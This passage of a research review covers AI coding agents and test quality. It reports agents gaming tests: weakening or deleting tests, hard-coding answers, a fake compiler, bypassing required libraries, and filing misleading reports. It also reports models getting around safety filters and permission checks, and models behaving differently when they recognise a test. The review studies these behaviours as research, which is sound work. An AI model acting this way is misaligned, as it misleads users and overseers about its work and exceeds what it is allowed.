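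The researchers also sent the message to five models in the conversation where each had made the mistake. With one message and one try, the models repaired 29% to 45% of the requests they had got wrong. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after a failed one. Agents probably repair the easier mistakes, so some of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the repair.

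A message that names the failing tests helps much more than an uninformative one. In the original conversation, it let GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repair about 46% of their mistakes in one try instead of about 30%. They needed three or four tries with the uninformative message to do as well. In new conversations, naming the tests raised the repair rate from 16.8% to 44.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 12.6% to 37.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither model matched its higher rate with the uninformative message, even after four tries. The specific message also led to larger changes, and the repair attempts broke a working test about 12% of the time, up from 7% for Opus 5.5 and 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

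In the shop, a customer can report "I ordered exactly 100 and paid full price" without reading any code. That detail helps the agent find the mistake, whereas "the discount is wrong" would not.

In these experiments the hidden tests decided when to send the message, so it was almost always right. A team has no such tests, and the models did little better than chance when they had to judge finished work themselves. A person who tries each feature will catch many mistakes but will also sometimes complain about code that works. To measure the cost of false alarms, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random in 100 chains:

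| Model, in one continuing conversation | No messages | No false alarms | 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | 1 in 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

The percentages are the share of chains in which every request passed, after a repair if necessary. Occasional false alarms did little harm, because about 98% of the unnecessary repair attempts left the code working. But when the researchers rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the benefit disappeared.

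False alarms did more damage when each repair began in a new conversation. When one in ten correct submissions drew a false alarm, an unnecessary repair broke a working test 3.5% to 11.4% of the time among the five models with results. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the chains with no false alarms, 69% with no messages at all, and 67% when half of correct submissions drew a false alarm.

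## When passing the tests becomes the goal

A message that names the failing tests helps an agent find its mistakes, but it also shows the agent exactly what has to change for the tests to pass. Suppose the shop's tests cover orders of 50, 100 and 150. A function that stores the right price for each of those orders and charges full price for everything else will pass all the tests but give no discount on an order of 200. Any fixed set of tests has this weakness, because it checks a limited number of cases and many different programs can pass it.

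Reward hacking means raising a measured score, such as the share of tests passed, without achieving the goal the score stands for. An agent can do this without planning to. It often works on one failing test at a time, and the smallest change that makes a test pass may fix only the case in that test.

### From oversight to evasion

Some programs that pass their tests without doing the job are honest but incomplete, while others are deliberate evasions. Any of these could happen in the shop:

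| What happens | Example | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|
| Features work alone but not together | The discount works and gift vouchers work, but an order with both gets the wrong price | The agent built and tested each feature separately |
| A weakened assertion | A test that required a price of 90 now accepts any price above zero | The agent could not make the exact check pass |
| A deleted test | The test for an order of 100 disappears, and the remaining tests pass | The agent gave up on the test, or took the file for one of its own |
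| A special-cased input | The code charges 90 for an order of exactly 100 and full price for 101 | The agent fitted the code to the test instead of the request |
| An edited test file | The agent changes the owner's tests, against instructions, so that they accept the wrong price | The agent put a pass ahead of the instructions |

The cases lower in the table are more often deliberate, but the action alone doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat, because a wrong test does need changing.

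*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) records a weakened assertion and a deleted test in a system that tested a large web application. The system's agents chose what to test, wrote the tests and repaired the ones that failed. Lee analysed 300 of the system's reports, which covered ten groups of related tests over 126 days.

In one group, a test required a value to be exactly 5. During the fourth repair, the agent changed the test to accept any "truthy" value, which in programming includes any number except zero and any text that isn't empty. In another group, a test of page navigation kept failing. The agent deleted it on the seventh retry, and the final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. Seven of the ten groups ended with every remaining test passing, but only five did so without the agent weakening or deleting a test.

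Lee traces these changes to the lack of an oracle, a reliable record of what each test should check. We can't tell from one system with ten groups of tests how common such changes are elsewhere. But the example shows that a pass rate can rise because the number of tests has fallen, so the rate needs to be reported with the number of tests.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing visible tests can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to the core of an operating system, about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a specification and visible tests that it could run as it worked. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, separate visible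 tests cover joining two tables and grouping the results, while a hidden test may require both in one query.

The benchmark's main measure is the difference between two pass rates:

**Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed**

Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests could separate good programs from bad ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

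The worst gaps were larger on larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Programs of the same size can differ in how neatly they divide into parts and how awkwardly their features interact.

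The clearest case of cheating came when Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs, and wrote a "compiler" that recognised each test program and returned the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the stored answers instead because they scored higher. Even if an agent cheats only occasionally, a program that always keeps the version with the most passes will tend to select the cheating.

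### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. However, much of their evidence could instead reflect the agents' inability to build a program whose parts worked together.

Weaker models had larger gaps because they scored about as well as stronger models on the visible tests, where an agent can repair one failure after another, but much worse on the hidden ones. One would expect this if the gap mostly reflected a lack of skill. Testing features in combination also produces a gap without any gaming. If each feature works in 90% of new situations, a test that combines three will pass only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

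Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from a joined table. The researchers say this failure was not deliberate.

The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could build the whole program but had stopped once they passed the visible tests, the new tests should have closed the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard.

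Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler outside the benchmark, under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench's visible tests, so nobody could have fitted the program to them. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it failed to reject invalid programs. The large test collection used to develop it checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

Whether an agent can't do the work or has found a shortcut, the result for the user is much the same, since the tests pass and the program fails. The gap therefore fairly measures how much the visible tests overstate the work, but it is a poor measure of cheating because it includes both cases. The cause matters when a team chooses a remedy, because a stronger model or a smaller task may help an agent that can't do the work but won't necessarily stop one that has found a shortcut.

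Longer runs did not reliably help. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. They sped up an isolated piece of code in a larger share of tasks than they sped up the complete program, and the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The researchers also had the agents review their own progress for signs of gaming. When a review followed every big improvement in the score, the share of graphics tasks where the gain was only apparent fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, the same reviews raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

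### What agents deliver when they can run the tests

An agent can pass correct tests and still not deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table for web pages in a different programming framework and deliver it as a library, a package of code that other programs can reuse. The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

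The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. In 6 of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The tests operated a web page, so an agent using them also had to build a demonstration page with the table on it. The researchers then checked whether the page used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard.

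| Result | No access to tests (6 runs) | Access to tests (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in 11 runs, 161 in one |
| Runs where the library provided all four functions | 6 | 5 |
| Runs where the demonstration page bypassed the library for at least one function | 0 | 7 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. They scored almost perfectly when they had the tests, but in seven runs they wrote some of the functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own versions were missing or unused. The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a real library.

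To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the resizing code in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they made the same change to a library that Claude's demonstration page did use, 12 of the 29 failed.

A developer who installed one of the bypassed libraries might find that sorting was missing, or that no test had ever run the sorting code. The equivalent in the shop would be asking for a pricing function that both the website and the phone app can use, and getting a discount that exists only on the website's checkout page. A test that places an order through the website would still pass.

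The agents' reports didn't mention the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported implementing the table with its sorting, selection and resizing, but the code was a single 1,758-line file with no library. In another run, the agent said it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

Giving the agents access to the tests also led them to do less testing of their own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in the six runs with access.

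Instructions may have made some difference. In half of the runs with access to the tests, the prompt described them as a development aid and not the goal. Claude's page used the library for everything in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run where it used the tests, regardless of the prompt.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them. It does fit the broader definition used here, because the score rose while the library got worse or disappeared. The study had only one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The lower scores without access may also be partly due to the set-up, because those agents built no demonstration page and the researchers had to write code to connect each library to the tests.

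### Giving agents an opportunity to cheat

Benchmarks can test for gaming more directly by making it easy and checking whether agents do it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with test cases and the script that ran them, all of which the agents could read and edit. To detect gaming, the researchers kept some other test cases hidden, watched for edits to the test files and had language models judge the final code. They then reviewed the flagged attempts themselves.

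On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear cheating was rare. Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code on 0.7% of them and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, while Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro modified the tests on 0.7%. On 20.7% of the problems, Claude Code submitted shortcuts that worked for many cases but not in general. The researchers counted these separately because such code may be an honest best effort.

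The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On these, Codex hard-coded the expected test answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few to estimate precise rates, but agents seem much more likely to cheat when an honest solution can't pass the tests.

None of the three detection methods was perfect:

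- **Hidden tests** missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed them all. They also flagged a few honest solutions that were too slow or had overlooked an unusual case.
- **Checks for file edits** found Gemini deleting the test script after it had solved the problem correctly. The researchers think it had learned to clean up its own test files.
- **Model judges** did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, though the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems to test the judges on.

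The May 2026 version of the study adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It found no clear overall trend in cheating, although cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so they have less need to cheat on them and may still cheat on harder work.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the specification. In the shop example, the specification would put the price of an order of 100 at 90, while a test required 80. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking these rules.

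GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected value in the tests, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one changed value. To pass, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that detected a particular test and code that returned different outputs for the same input.

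These rates group together behaviours that a user might judge very differently. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the agents had corrected a wrong test, which is arguably what a developer would want. Those agents disobeyed an instruction, but correcting a wrong test does far less harm than writing a program that charges 80 to satisfy it.

The rates also depended on the instructions and on what else the agent could do. On short problems with contradictory tests, replacing loose instructions with strict ones reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, it reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. But when agents could end the task by asking for a person to step in, the rate fell to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 used this option much less. Giving agents more chances to resubmit raised the average rate across models from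 33% to 38%.

Model judges were also worse at detecting cheating here than in EvilGenie. They caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the code is larger and an odd change is easier to justify.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results, covers newer models than the 2025 ones in ImpossibleBench. On Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time. When told not to cheat, they still did so 20.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively. These results show that the behaviour continued into 2026, but not how much models have improved since GPT-5, because the problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench.

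### How training can teach it

Companies train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In coding, the check is often a set of tests, so the model is rewarded for passing them whether or not the program is correct.

Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes the tests one time in 20 and a shortcut passes one time in two. The shortcut is then ten times as likely to earn a reward, so a model trained on many such tasks may learn to try shortcuts whenever it gets stuck.

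Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches among those that had passed their tests. The patches came from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model whose developers had kept 5,016 recorded runs because their patches passed. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix and compared their behaviour with it. In 19.4% of cases, the patch gave a different result from the reference fix in a situation that the issue described.

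Many of those differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model reviewed them and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. Further model reviews gave estimates from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases. The patches classified as wrong had all passed the tests. One made an exception for the exact item that the test examined, and another detected the tests' random inputs and returned stored answers. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of 589 components.

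More capable models are better at finding such weaknesses. Rajan asked two models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed but behaved differently from the developers' fix for 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8% on average, but the difference affected a case mentioned in the issue in only 21.8%.

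It is less clear how much harm a small share of wrong rewards does. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, and another in which cheating in just 1% of a model's training examples led to severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. But Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which faulty tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. Rajan also cites research in which models that learned to game real coding tasks later misbehaved in other ways.

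Gaming tests may be part of a broader habit of bluffing. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models that cheat more often as agents also tend to invent plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This correlation might come from a general tendency to bluff or from something else the models share, such as their developers' priorities. When models misrepresented their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive.

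### The rates that laboratories report

Agents misbehave much less often in ordinary use than on impossible tasks. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety report for the GPT-5.6 models, acknowledges that they go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include inventing research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI partly blames an excessive eagerness to complete the task.

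OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement over the previous generation on a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test after a known incident, and a model that does well on it could still find other shortcuts.

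Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with those checks turned off. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of its monitored outputs, the model was trying to finish the user's task. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.25%, which counts whole tasks, because one task can involve hundreds of outputs. Anthropic's figure also covers a narrower kind of behaviour than gaming tests.

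Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The paper criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

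*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited benchmark results for unearned passes, in which an agent passes without properly doing the task. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had 4 in 48 cases, GPT-6 Astra had none in 41, and Claude Fable 5.1 had none in 50. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 had 2 in 67 and GPT-6 Astra had none in 68. Samples this small could show no unearned passes even if the true rate were 5% to 9%.

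The rate of cheating can be much higher when a shortcut is easy to take. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and, in one experiment, gave them internet access. The instructions prohibited cheating, but a panel of nine model judges flagged it in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these cases, the agent had looked up the original program's source code.

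## Measuring the quality of the tests agents write

A shortcut can pass only if the tests accept a wrong program. The studies so far exposed weak tests by running hidden ones, which a team at work doesn't have. The team can still measure the quality of its own tests with two standard metrics, coverage and mutation score.

### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage is the share of a program that runs when its tests run. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, give the usual formula for lines:

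**Line coverage = lines that the tests execute / all executable lines × 100**

Branch coverage applies the same idea to decisions. To cover both branches of the shop's discount rule, the tests need one order that gets the discount and one that doesn't.

Coverage shows which code the tests run, but not whether they check the results. Mutation testing gives better evidence of that. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>` in place of `>=`. It then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original program fails on the mutant.

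**Mutation score = mutants caught / all valid mutants × 100**

Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, count a mutant as valid if it compiles and doesn't exceed a time limit.

Here is the shop's correct function, with two weak tests:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total

def test_large_order():
    assert amount_due(150) < 150

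def test_small_order():
    assert amount_due(50) > 0
```

The tests run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%. Now suppose a tool creates ten mutants:

| Change | Effect | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | An order of exactly 100 gets no discount | No |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Only orders below 100 get the discount | Yes |
| `100` becomes `110` | Orders of 100 to just under 110 get no discount | No |
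| `100` becomes `50` | The discount starts at 50 | No |
| `0.9` becomes `0.8` | The discount is 20% | No |
| `0.9` becomes `0` | Large orders are free | No |
| `total * 0.9` becomes `total / 0.9` | Large orders cost more than full price | Yes |
| `total * 0.9` becomes `total - 0.9` | Large orders get 0.9 off instead of 10% | No |
| `return total` becomes `return total + 1` | Small orders cost 1 too much | No |
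| `return total` becomes `return 1` | Every small order costs 1 | No |

The tests catch 2 of the 10 mutants, a mutation score of 20%. If the agent instead tests that an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90, coverage stays at 100% but the tests catch all 10.

A perfect score means only that the tests caught every mutant the tool made. For example, if `>=` is changed to `==`, the function still passes both of the better tests but gives no discount on an order of 200.

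### Mutants that change nothing

No test can catch a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. Suppose the shop gives each customer the larger of two discounts:

```python
def best_discount(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

Changing `>` to `>=` affects the comparison only when the two discounts are equal, and then the function returns the same number either way. Programmers call such a change an equivalent mutant.

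*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. At 20%, tests that catch every real fault score only 80%, the same as tests that miss a fifth of the faults in a program with no equivalent mutants. No program can recognise equivalent mutants in every case, so someone has to check the mutants that survive. That work, and the computation needed to run the tests on every mutant, have kept mutation testing from being used more widely.

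### Do the scores track real faults?

Mutants are small, artificial changes, while real bugs are often larger and more complex. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked whether tests that score well also detect real bugs. They took 318 functions from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects with both the faulty and the corrected code. Eleven models from 2025, two of them in two settings, wrote 101,123 tests. Each wrote one set of tests from the corrected version of a function and another from the faulty version. A set detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

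Writing tests from corrected code imitates regression testing, where the code already works and the tests check that later changes don't break it. In this situation, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage and mutation scores also detected more bugs. Each measure had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection, on a scale from −1 to 1, which is strong but rests on only 13 data points, one for each model and setting.

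The relationship almost disappeared among tests from a single model, where the correlation with coverage was typically below 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that coverage accounts for about 4% of the variation in bugs detected. The scores may therefore help a team choose which model should write its tests, but they are a poor guide to which of that model's tests are good. The number of tests also correlated only weakly with the number of bugs detected.

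When the models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage was a poor guide to the quality of the tests in every comparison. For example, the same model wrote two tests of a function that compares two pieces of text, one from the correct code and one from the faulty code. Both tests used the same two texts, but the one written from the faulty code had the wrong expected result, an error that coverage doesn't reveal.

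Mutation testing can't find an existing bug because it starts from tests that pass on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes the bug. In the shop example, suppose the function has the faulty `>` and an agent has written a test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100. The test passes, so the tool keeps it. One mutant changes `>` to `>=`, which repairs the function. The wrong test fails on the repaired copy, and this raises the mutation score.

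An agent that has just written a function and its tests is usually in this second situation, because nobody yet knows whether the function is right. A high score on new code means the tests check for the code's current behaviour, which may include mistakes.

### Tests written before the code exists

Hiding the code prevents agents from copying from it. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called Req2Test-Bench. It contains 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each paired with a test written by the project's developers. The requirements follow a common format that the shop's owner could also use: given an order of 100, when the customer checks out, then the price is 90.

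The agent received a requirement, the names of the functions to call and the project with the relevant code removed. It had to write the test without ever seeing the feature run. The researchers then ran the test on the complete project and on its mutants, and counted it as adequate only if it passed and caught every mutant that the developers' own test caught. These are the results for the five combinations that used high reasoning effort, on 2,051 of the requirements:

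| Agent and model | Test passes | Test is adequate | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 33.8% | $0.24 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 35.9% | $0.68 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5% | 34.4% | $0.16 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 31.3% | $1.16 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 28.3% | $0.04 |

The standard for adequacy is strict. Tests failed if they missed even one of the mutants that the developers' tests caught, which averaged about 121 per requirement. Passing tests from Codex with DeepSeek caught 91% of these mutants on average. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 95% of the mutants, Codex with DeepSeek still met it on only 53.9% of the requirements.

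Many of these mutants are also easy to catch. Only about 34 of the 121 could be caught only by the developers' final checks, and the rest made the test fail even with those checks removed. This helps to explain why the agents look so much better here than in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, who deliberately kept faults that were hard to find. In that experiment, tests written from a description detected about a quarter of the faults.

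Most of the inadequate tests ran the faulty code but did not fail. Among those from Codex with DeepSeek, 77.9% executed at least one mutant that the developers' test caught, and still passed. A coverage report would not reveal this problem, because it would count those lines as covered.

Qi and colleagues examined why 200 tests were inadequate. In 90% to 99% of them, depending on the agent and model, the requirement did not fully specify the starting conditions or the expected result. One requirement for python-docx, a library that handles Word documents, involved a style whose settings the developers' test loads from a prepared file. Codex with GPT-6 Sol instead built the style directly in its test code, so the test bypassed most of the library. The test passed but caught only 10 of the 110 mutants. On python-docx tasks of this kind, 81.8% of tests that opened a prepared file were adequate,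 compared with 24.6% of tests that built the starting state themselves.

In other cases, the requirement mentioned a few fields of a response, while the developers' test compared the whole response. A person would have needed to know the project to write the stronger check. But in 120 of the 200 cases, the missing information was in the files the agent had, so a more thorough search might have found it.

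Better instructions were a cheaper way to improve the tests than a bigger model. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much as GPT-6 Luna but wrote adequate tests for only 3 percentage points more of the requirements. Adding one paragraph that told the agent to set up each test with the project's own files and helper functions raised the share by 6 to 15 points on two of the projects. When one of the researchers spelled out the expected results of 17 requirements in ordinary language, GPT-6 Luna wrote adequate tests for 14 of them, up from 2. That researcher had seen what the developers' tests checked, so the experiment shows how much complete requirements help, though someone still has to write them.

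Two features of the benchmark may make agents look worse than they would in practice. It scores each test against a single developer's version, although a test that checks less may still fit the wording of the requirement. It also removes the tests for all the other requirements, which an agent could normally imitate.

### Aiming faults at the gaps

Standard mutation tools apply the same simple changes everywhere, and most of the results are useless. Kiele and colleagues instead gave a model a short Python function, the problem it solves and its existing tests, and asked for a subtly wrong version that would still pass. They then checked whether the new version was wrong by running a much larger set of tests that the model couldn't see.

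When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the existing tests, it produced a confirmed fault that escaped them 87.8% of the time on a set of 164 problems. When it couldn't see them, the rate was 12.2%, mostly because the tests caught its mutants. Only 4.4% of the mutants from mutmut, a standard tool, were confirmed faults that escaped the tests. On a second set of 378 problems, the corresponding figures were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%.

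Each fault of this kind shows which test is missing. A model given the shop's tests for orders of 99 and 100 might propose changing `>=` to `==`, which those tests would miss but a test for an order of 200 would catch. The share of these faults that the tests catch isn't a useful score, though, because the model picks faults that the tests are likely to miss.

Gemini also wrote 65 mutants that passed the larger collection of tests. One of the researchers reviewed them and judged that 49 were real bugs, 9 were equivalent mutants and 7 exploited a gap in the problem statement. One such problem was to merge three dictionaries (lists of named values), with no rule for which value to keep if the same name appeared twice. So the method can find gaps in a specification as well as in the tests. It is not yet known whether it works on large projects. All the functions here were short, and the model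 started from a correct solution, which a team checking new code doesn't have.

In Chang and colleagues' system, two agents compete over several rounds, one writing tests and the other writing mutants that the tests miss. On Defects4J, it detected faults at a rate 8.56% higher than the best earlier method based on language models and 50.20% higher than EvoSuite. This system, too, treats the current program as correct, so its tests mainly catch faults introduced by later changes.

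Meta has used a system called ACH to write tests for its own products. ACH generates mutants, filters out the equivalent ones and has a language model write tests to catch the rest. According to Bruches and colleagues, Meta's engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests in a trial that covered thousands of classes (units of code) in its Android apps. Many of the accepted tests ran no additional lines of code but considerably improved the mutation score, as the tests for orders of 99 and 100 did in the shop example. Acceptance shows that an engineer thought a test was worth keeping, which is weaker evidence of the tests' quality than a count of the real faults they later caught.

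### What agents add to real projects

Much of the evidence on ordinary projects comes from AIDev, a collection of about 933,000 pull requests that five coding agents made on GitHub. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined the 33,596 pull requests from AIDev's more popular projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

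The two ends of that comparison involve different agents. All the January pull requests came from Devin, and more than two-thirds of the July ones came from Codex, which had only just appeared in May. The change from May to July is more informative, because all five agents were active in both months:

| Agent | With tests, May 2025 | With tests, July 2025 | Pull requests in July |
|---|---|---|---|
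| Claude Code | 43% | 55% | 244 |
| Codex | 31% | 58% | 9,089 |
| Copilot | 35% | 44% | 2,098 |
| Cursor | 14% | 23% | 1,029 |
| Devin | 31% | 34% | 679 |

Every agent's share rose, though Devin's did so only slightly, and Codex accounts for most of the overall increase. Agents also included tests more often in pull requests that added features (30% to 58%, depending on the agent) than in those for documentation (at most 13%).

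*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,232 commits (saved sets of changes) that added tests to ten TypeScript projects. Agents wrote 16.4% of these commits. Their tests were about as long as those written by people but had a median of two assertions each, against one. By contrast, the throwaway scripts that Chen and colleagues studied had about five print statements for every assertion. Agents may write more careful tests when the tests are meant to stay in the project, or people may remove the poor ones. The comparison covers only tests that survived into each project's latest release, and in one project people had changed or removed every test the agents wrote.

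Yoshimoto and colleagues also report that agents' tests improved coverage about as much as people's did. They could measure this in only three projects, with 59 commits by agents, and the agents' average change in line coverage was between 0 and 0.072 percentage points. It is hard to learn anything from changes that small, because a test that runs 20 new lines in a 50,000-line project raises coverage by 0.04 points, however good the test is.

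Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, avoided the problem by measuring coverage only on the lines that the agent had added or changed:

**Coverage of a change = changed lines that the tests execute / all executable changed lines × 100**

Researchers ran each project's tests with and without the agent's own tests on merged pull requests from AIDev. The existing tests alone covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests, the existing tests didn't run any changed lines, so passing them gave the agent no evidence that the changed code worked.

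Where agents included tests in a pull request, those tests raised average coverage of the changed code from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests with tests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

These last two figures are similar but have different causes. In Java, the existing tests had often covered every changed line, so the agent's tests couldn't raise coverage, though they may still have checked something useful. That was rare in Python. Three-quarters of the Python pull requests that showed no gain in coverage did add new tests, but those tests ran other code. Error handling was tested least in both languages. More than 80% of the changed lines in blocks that catch errors were untested, although the Java figure comes from only 43 lines.

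Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests to compare, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. The largest comparison suggests that people leave about as much untested, at least in Java. For *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), Milanese, Salzano and colleagues collected 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, up to April 2026. In the 95 projects they could build, they found no difference between agents and people in how much of a code change the tests covered. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, but only 11 projects had enough data for that comparison.

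Their study also shows that pooling projects can be misleading. Across all projects, 60.1% of the 18,375 pull requests that agents had helped with changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Within the same project, however, and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part. In a project where 59% of pull requests made without agents change tests, this would mean about 70% of those made with agents do.

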